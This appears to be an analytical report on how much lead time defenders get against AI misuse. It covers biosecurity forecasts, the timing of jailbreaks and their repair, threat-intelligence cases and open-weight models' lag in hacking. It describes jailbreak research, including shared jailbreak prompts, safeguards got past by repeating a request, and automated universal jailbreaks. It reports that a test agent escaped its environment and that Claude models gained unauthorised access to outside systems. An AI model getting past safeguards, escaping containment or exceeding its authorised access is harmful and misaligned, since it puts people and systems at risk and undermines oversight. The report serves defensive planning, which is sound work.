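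Planning a weapon is also much easier than making one. In an earlier trial by Meta, Llama 3 did not significantly help people with little or moderate training plan attacks, but it was much weaker than the models of 2025. Neither trial tested whether participants could carry out the laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test comes somewhat closer to measuring this, because its questions cover how to solve practical problems that arise in experiments. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test and beat 94% of the experts on questions chosen to match their fields.

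In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked biology specialists and experienced forecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the test. Most of the specialists did not expect this before 2030, but o3 had already done it by the spring of 2025. If a rule had required defensive work to begin two years before the expected date, the work would have begun in 2028, about three years too late.

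A judgement about AI and virus design went out of date almost as quickly, after five months. *ADAPT* reports that in April 2025 the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not design a virus able to reproduce itself. That September, researchers published working AI-generated genomes of a virus that infects bacteria, though these closely resembled natural ones and screening could still detect them.

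The institute also asked how likely it was, in a given year, that people would cause a biological catastrophe, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The table shows the median answers and, for each, the chance of no catastrophe in the 26 years since the mousepox paper if the yearly risk had stayed at that level.

| What AI can do | Specialists' yearly risk | Forecasters' yearly risk | Chance of 26 quiet years |
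|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% | 91–92% |
| Match a top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% | 68–83% |
| Give novices substantial practical help | 2.3% | 3% | 45–55% |

Even the highest estimate is compatible with the absence of such a catastrophe so far. History therefore gives little reason to prefer one forecast over another, and a large increase in risk could go unnoticed for years. Catastrophes are also much rarer than misuse. The first misuse might be a failed release or a single poisoning, so lead time could end long before any catastrophe.

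### Why so little misuse has come to light

One explanation is that almost nobody has both the desire and the skill to do this. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Diggans says Twist referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He contrasts this with computer security, where many people constantly try to break in, and thinks the number who really want to misuse biology "may be very close to zero".

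Skill is also a barrier, because a written method leaves out much of what experienced researchers know from practice, such as how to tell that an experiment is going wrong. The Congressional Research Service noted that repeating the H5N1 work would take further technical knowledge even with the methods published. An attacker also has to produce and handle physical material, which takes time and creates opportunities to intervene. Software attackers face no comparable obstacle, so it makes sense that published biological findings go unused for longer than published software flaws.

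It could also be luck that nobody has yet misused any of the five findings, since people with both the training and the intent are rare. Such people do exist. *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* reports that a mass murderer with training in virology tried and failed to obtain samples of Ebola in 1992. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Neither man needed any of the five findings.

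Twist's figures are better evidence about intent than the absence of attacks, because they would include people who tried and failed. But they cover only the orders that one company's checks caught, and they leave out anyone who wanted to cause harm but never ordered DNA. The Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so nobody can be confident that suspicious orders elsewhere would be discovered.

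These explanations have very different consequences for AI. The rate of misuse is roughly the number of people capable of it multiplied by the yearly chance that each one tries and succeeds. In an invented example, 10,000 people are capable and each has a one-in-a-million chance, which gives a rate of 1% a year and a median lead time of 69 years. If AI models raise the number of capable people to 300,000 and the newcomers are no more inclined to cause harm, the rate rises to 30% a year and the median falls to about 2.3 years. If most people who want to cause harm are already experts, AI changes the rate much less.

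Failed attempts would help to show whether lack of skill or lack of intent has done more to prevent attacks. If lack of skill has been holding people back, suspicious orders and dangerous requests to AI models should become more common and more competent as the models improve. If few people have the intent, such orders and requests should stay rare even when the models give good help. Manufacturers and AI companies could report them consistently long before there were enough successful attacks to count.

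Three years is a defensible planning figure for a finding that only trained specialists can use, though a cautious planner would use 11 months, the figure obtained by treating the five findings as a single case. Neither figure is safe for an AI model that gives novices the missing skill, because both rest mostly on years when novices had no such help. The last two years alone support no more than four months at 90%. The real lead time is probably longer, because few people seem to have tried, but a developer who wants to rely on more than four months needs evidence about intent, which a test of the model cannot provide.

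## Estimating the gap from jailbreaks

Evidence about intent matters less if a model's safeguards stop people who want to cause harm from getting its help. But people have got past safeguards within days of a release, and developers have often noticed harmful use only after it began. Defenders therefore can't plan on safeguards holding for a predictable time after release.

### Three intervals that are easy to confuse

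Three intervals related to jailbreaks are distinct from the lead time. The time to first jailbreak runs from a model's release until somebody gets past its safeguards. The time to harm runs from the discovery of a jailbreak until somebody uses it to do damage. The repair time runs from when the developer learns of a jailbreak until they block it.

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model on 1 March. On 4 March a criminal finds a jailbreak and uses it the same evening to break into a business. The company notices the jailbreak on 20 April and blocks it on 22 April. The time to first jailbreak is three days, the time to harm is zero and the repair time is two days, but the lead time is −47 days. If the company published only its repair time, it would seem to have responded quickly, even though the criminal had a working jailbreak for seven weeks.

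The time to harm is likely to be near zero. Unlike a software flaw or a biological finding, a jailbreak needs no further work, and anyone who receives a copy can use it at once. If the finder wants to misuse it, the developer will probably learn of the jailbreak from the misuse, and the lead time will be negative. Defenders get a positive lead time only if they find the jailbreak first, and it ends when an attacker uses the same jailbreak or another that works as well.

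### The prompts people shared in 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Fewer than ten of the prompts date from December 2022, and the most widely copied family first appeared on 8 January, 39 days after the release. The first jailbreak therefore took about a month at most, and possibly much less, because someone may have found one earlier and kept it private.

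Some people did keep jailbreak prompts private. Users of one family of prompts, which started on Discord, asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. The prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer who watched only the public sites would have learned of them more than three months late.

The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 families of near-copies. About nine in ten families were small and circulated for an average of 42 days, while the 11 largest averaged 208 days. Some of the largest were still spreading when the collection ended, so their true average is longer.

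A jailbreak prompt can keep circulating after it stops working. Shen and colleagues measured how long prompts worked by testing five from each of the 11 largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They asked 390 questions, five times each, on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
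|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The June version came out five months after the most copied family appeared, and the prompts worked about as well on it as before. They mostly stopped working only with the November version, ten months after that family appeared. OpenAI may have blocked some of them in the ChatGPT app in the meantime, which tests of dated versions would not show.

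The November version was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one. It even refused to add one and one when the request included a known jailbreak prompt, so the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. This kind of safeguard is narrow, since the researchers usually needed fewer than ten attempts to get better results from a blocked prompt, and three less popular prompts still worked more than 80% of the time.

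### How much work a universal jailbreak takes

Several developers have since added classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the later system took over seven hours and required a new technique.

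That is a 40-fold increase in effort, but seven hours still fits within a working day. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. By late 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts, but one capable attacker is enough to end the lead time.

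Prize contests show what larger and less expert groups can do. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and VentureBeat reports that none succeeded.

A public challenge then ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak.

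The different outcomes do not show that the prototype was stronger. Participants in the earlier programme spent about 16 hours each. If participants in the public challenge spent as long, they found one universal jailbreak in roughly 5,600 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours of work would more often than not produce no universal jailbreak.

The classifiers help against ordinary attempts. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker whose attempts each had a 4.4% chance of succeeding would still get an answer about once in 23 tries, although one answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

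Automation has since made hours of expert work a less reliable measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That July, the research non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measured effort in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

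| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

These figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little skill. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI deliberately left some known attacks out of the test. A skilled attacker could therefore pay less than $14,000.

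An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the time to first jailbreak for a capability depends on the weakest safeguards among all the models that have it. A year spent improving one developer's classifiers may give defenders no extra time if a competitor's model can do the same dangerous thing for $58.

### Misuse in developers' own reports

Tests and contests measure how long it takes to get past safeguards, but finding out when harm follows requires real cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describe criminals and spies who used Claude.

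| Case | What Anthropic reports about the timing |
|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | Possibly 17 or more organisations affected in a month |
| Espionage against Vietnamese infrastructure | A nine-month campaign |
| Sale of ransomware, software that locks files for ransom | On sale from January 2025, disclosed that August |
| Malware by a Russian-speaking developer | On a public virus-scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code |
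| Political hacking in Europe, spring 2026 | A month of attacks using stolen access keys |
| North Korean hacking group, October 2024 | Two accounts banned before the group sent a single prompt |

The lead time was negative in every case except the last, because misuse came before detection. Anthropic's staff found both the extortion and the Vietnamese campaign through ad hoc searches for threats, and set up new automated detection afterwards. In the North Korean case, automated checks immediately banned two of four new accounts, and the group abandoned the others. This defence worked because Anthropic recognised internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to the group, before any safeguard on the model's answers came into play.

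The two-hour case is the best evidence of how quickly a model's help can lead to harm. Uploads to VirusTotal, where people have suspicious files checked, came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic takes this as a possible sign that the malware was already in use. The developer could also have uploaded some samples to see whether antivirus programs would catch them, so two hours is a plausible but unconfirmed time to harm.

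Some of this misuse required no jailbreak. The 2025 report also covers North Korean workers who got remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. They mostly asked Claude for ordinary help with code, which safeguards aren't meant to block.

Five of the six lead times are negative, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often defenders are too late. Threat reports are about misuse, so they leave out most jailbreaks that a researcher reported and nobody abused. AISI's tests and Anthropic's contests have the opposite bias, because defenders organised the search. Combining the two sets would not give a representative sample, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks of each kind exist.

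Anthropic's reports leave out misuse it didn't detect. An attacker with a stolen access key looks like the customer who owns it, which helped the political hacker blend in for a month. A group that had broken into several companies used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so its reports exclude misuse of other models, including open-weight ones.

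Even for the cases it knows about, Anthropic rarely says when it first noticed the activity and when it closed the accounts. With those dates and the date of the first harmful request, outsiders could calculate how late detection was and whether it was improving.

Methods of misuse also continue after the accounts are closed. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Closing the original accounts may have stopped that campaign, but other defenders had at most ten months before the method was common.

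### How long repairs take

The recent repair with the clearest dates involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards so far. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. By 12 June the US government knew of their report and ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

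According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It announced the classifier on 30 June and restored access the next day. The time to first jailbreak was at most three days, and the repair took about 18 days from the government's order. The classifier may have been ready sooner, since the government also had to lift its order before Anthropic could restore access.

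Suspending a hosted model takes hours and works against every jailbreak, including undiscovered ones. But it cuts off all legitimate users, so a developer will hesitate to do it on weak evidence. A new classifier takes longer but disrupts legitimate users less. In this case, the disruption is that it wrongly flags more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

Eighteen days is much shorter than the ten months it took for the 2023 prompts to stop working. One likely reason is that a developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. If it keeps that promise, repair times could fall to days or hours, though a quick filter may block one technique and miss its variations.

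A faster repair does not help the people harmed before the developer knew about the problem. In the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity only after the attacker had targeted at least 17 organisations. Searching for jailbreaks before release is more useful, because the developer can fix them while attackers have no access. For example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a classifier system it had not yet released.

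### Jailbreaks that add no real help

A jailbreak is dangerous only if the model then gives help that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. AISI notes that its own tests measure whether a model complies with a request, not whether a novice could use the answer. The 2023 figures are even weaker evidence of danger, because Shen and colleagues' forbidden topics included legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered most questions on both without any jailbreak.

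The Fable 5 case supports this objection. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but outsiders could check the claim by repeating the comparison. If the claim is right, the three days from release to jailbreak are weak evidence of how long it would take to gain access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities.

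A draft severity scale from Anthropic accounts for this objection in its scoring. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The scale compares the model with the tools available on the day of the assessment. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner detects that flaw.

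A jailbreak that gives attackers no extra help today can become dangerous when a stronger model comes out. Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. The most prolific sharer in their data quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Attackers can therefore collect and practise techniques on harmless models, and may have one ready on the day a dangerous model is released. Developers who dismiss such techniques as minor lose the chance to block them in advance.

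Attackers can also get real help from less capable models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of illicit copying. But one group used older or weaker Claude models to break into a software provider and take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The objection is a good reason to ignore many jailbreaks when estimating lead time for a new capability, but it does not show that jailbreaks that do give real help are rare or slow to appear.

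### Turning effort into time

Safeguards are usually rated by the effort needed to defeat them, and converting that effort into time requires knowing how many people are trying. In Anthropic's first contest, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this implies with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. Suppose the average is exactly 1,000 hours and success is equally likely in any hour.

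| People searching, 20 hours a week each | Average time to a universal jailbreak | Time until the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | Just under 4 days |
| 100 | 3.5 days | About 9 hours |

Even if only ten people were searching for a jailbreak, a response that began on release day would have to finish within four days to have a 90% chance of being done before they found one. Experts like AISI's would shorten this time further, and nobody knows in advance how many people will try. If only safeguards keep a capability from the public, a cautious planner should therefore assume no lead time after release and finish the slow defensive work beforehand.

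Safeguards still make misuse easier to see. On a hosted model, every failed jailbreak attempt passes through the developer's computers, and both the public challenge and FAR.AI's tests involved hundreds of thousands of messages. A developer who notices an attacker searching for a jailbreak early can close the accounts before the search succeeds. But the Vietnamese campaign lasted nine months even though it also ran through Anthropic's computers. A developer who wants to count an attacker's search as lead time should first measure how quickly it notices one, for example by hiring testers to attack the model without warning the staff who monitor it.

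## Estimating how long a capability stays restricted

If safeguards can fail within days of a release, defenders have to do their slow work before outsiders get access to the capability. In hacking, open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in about four to seven months. But open weights are only one way a capability spreads, so a planner who counts on four months is assuming that it won't spread another way sooner.

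### How a restricted capability gets out

A developer can restrict access to its own model, but it can't stop others from building a similar one, and a rival may release one within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That was 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen. But OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 on its own computers, so an attacker still has to get past the company's safeguards.

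Users can strip the safeguards out of a model with open weights, but they may not need to. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times.

Theft would immediately give the thief the original model without its safeguards. Thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record is a poor guide to how long theft takes.

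Older models can also do more with a better harness, a program that gives a model tools, memory and a place to work. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both commercially available, to reproduce findings from more advanced models like Mythos Preview. Restricting the newest model does not prevent people from using older models this way, which may be possible before the newest model exists.

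Restricting access also doesn't protect anyone from the developer's own mistakes. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Nobody set out to misuse these models, but defenders who planned to act only once an attacker had access to them would have been too late.

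### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models with closed models released earlier. The stronger open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

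The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

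AISI therefore puts the open-weight lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from the short tasks and the higher one from the network attack. Its internal tests had given six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the new one depends mostly on a single model. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, partly because a model that stalls may be struggling with long tasks in general rather than lacking hacking skill. The true lag could be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

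Price is unlikely to delay attackers once a capability is openly available. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the April 2026 jump.

### Kimi K3 and the jump of April 2026

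Some evidence on how long a capability stays restricted came within weeks. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Besides the simulated network, the testers used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit.

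| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks (of 10 runs) | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

On average, Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole network attack once. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. If a single success is enough, an open-weight model reached this level less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. By July, however, open models had not succeeded reliably or taken over a browser component.

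Which standard to use depends on the attacker. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But in a real network, failed attempts may alert the defenders, and AISI's simulation had no defenders. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gives it initial access. Moonshot published the weights after the assessment, according to TechInformed, so anyone with suitable hardware can now use the model for such attacks.

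### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used it in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* to compare the most capable open and closed models since January. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Closed models often refuse to help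 with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn less of that skill than of others.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. An evaluator concerned about biology therefore can't use the general figure or the one for hacking, and AISI says its results apply only to hacking.

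The change from "four to seven" to "six to seven" is not evidence that the lag is growing, because AISI and Epoch AI used different hacking tests and different models. Epoch AI's figure is for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and also includes the period after closed models jumped ahead in April.

Even within hacking, the lag varies by skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures comparing its open model, GLM-5.3, with Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, with 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 exploit-writing tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247. On these figures, the open model had no lag in finding flaws but was well behind in exploiting them. A requirement should name the skill that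 makes the capability dangerous and use the lag for that skill.

Comparing release dates also underestimates the typical wait, because it gives the shortest one. Suppose closed models improve steadily and a new open model appears every three months, each equal to the best closed model of four months before. The January open model then matches the closed models of September, and the April one matches those of December. If closed models reached a capability in early October, the January model lacks it, so it first appears in an open model in April, after a six-month wait. Across all capabilities, the wait ranges from four to seven months and averages five and a half.

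### Mythos Preview as a natural experiment

The best-documented case is Mythos Preview, because Anthropic held a capability back while its competitors kept working towards the same level.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts it to selected defenders | 42 |
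| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards | 105 |
| Late July | Moonshot's planned date for publishing Kimi K3's weights | About 153 |
| Mid-August | Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 to selected security partners | About 171 |
| 16 October | Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking | 234 |

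Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the date of first internal use. The company detected the dangerous ability within the next six weeks. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking skill, although the company's safety policy did not require the restriction.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restricted release. Eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Some had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The organisations that joined in June extended access to industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major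 attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. According to its system card (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

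The prediction's window opened only in December 2026, so it is too early to say whether "many" companies will have the capability in time. But defenders need to know when the first such model is available outside its developer's control, and that seems to have happened sooner. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had the capability less than eight months after Anthropic had it internally, and a little over six months after the public announcement. Lee's Firefox exploits, built with GLM-5.3, support that judgement. Epoch AI reports that they cost only about $1,000 each.

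Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. This approach resembles Project Glasswing, but it kept the capability restricted for about two months at most.

By December 2026, anyone could use Fable 5 with its safeguards or run Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on their own hardware. Anthropic still restricts the Mythos models. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which offer Mythos 5.1 and fewer blocks on hacking requests. People outside the programme can get other models that hack well, so the restriction now mainly determines who can use the strongest models without safeguards.

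A single case cannot show how much these intervals vary. The announcement may also have shortened them by telling competitors what was possible. But Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, so other companies would probably have found the same ability in their own models anyway as those models improved.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of its findings. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint that hides the finding but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic had it when it claimed to.

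| Count | 22 May | 28 July | About 1 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Flaws patched | 75 (serious ones only) | Not given | 421 | 629 |
| CVE entries | Not given | 126 published | Disputed | 230 issued |

The July figures come from Garrity and the latest ones from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. By 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched about 12% of them. Patches covered less than 2% of all possible flaws. Since about the start of September, the models had found nearly 12,000 more, while maintainers had patched about 200.

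Many of the 37,966 findings may not matter. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed, but serious-looking findings got priority, so the share could be lower among the rest. The total also includes findings from Claude models other than Mythos Preview, going back to November 2025.

The ledger also leaves out much of the benefit. By Anthropic's count in May, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. A company can change its own code straight away, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

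Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's account. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the tiny number of patches odd and objected to the company's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, which would help attackers, but that reason does not explain the inconsistencies that Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in the published figures. At the time, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

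Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody else had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This is a small but direct sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait in the queue. An attacker who found one would have kept it secret. Z.ai has published its own ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, some of which Anthropic may have found but not yet reported.

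### Whether the restriction gave defenders useful time

Some critics think the capability was never really restricted. Aisle, a security start-up, gave small open models the relevant code and found that they could reproduce some of the findings Anthropic had showcased. Aspen Digital reports that Aisle also claims, more broadly, that widely available models in a good harness can match or exceed what Mythos Preview found in some open-source projects.

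Showing a model the relevant code removes much of the difficulty of finding a flaw. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had survived for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. A small model that recognises such a flaw when shown the right passage might also raise false alarms about thousands of harmless passages. Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it, and Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's previous model at exploiting flaws.

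But attackers often know where to look, from a patch or even a rumour, and the PaperCut attacker needed only a DeepSeek model. The restriction therefore probably gave defenders little extra time for flaws already public, and more for undiscovered ones.

Aspen Digital argues instead that restrictions will become less effective as open models catch up, and that governments should concentrate on equipping defenders. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused its requests to analyse the attack, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this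 overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Lambert thinks the delay before open models catch up is long enough to be a real benefit. The evidence supports this for organisations like Mozilla, which had early access, their own code and the staff to fix it. Volunteer maintainers benefited much less, because most of the flaws reported in their software were still unpatched when GLM-5.3 became available. A longer restriction on Mythos Preview would not have helped them much, since Anthropic does not control Z.ai's releases. Faster reporting and more help with patches would have helped more.

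### Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model

An open-weight developer can lengthen the lag by making its model worse at hacking before release. Moonshot announced on 24 October 2026 that it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company removed material related to cybersecurity from the training text and the exercises the model practised on, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these changes.

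The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the improvement of open-weight models at hacking without stopping it. Removing training material should be harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, because the model has less knowledge to recover. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could still train the skill back in.

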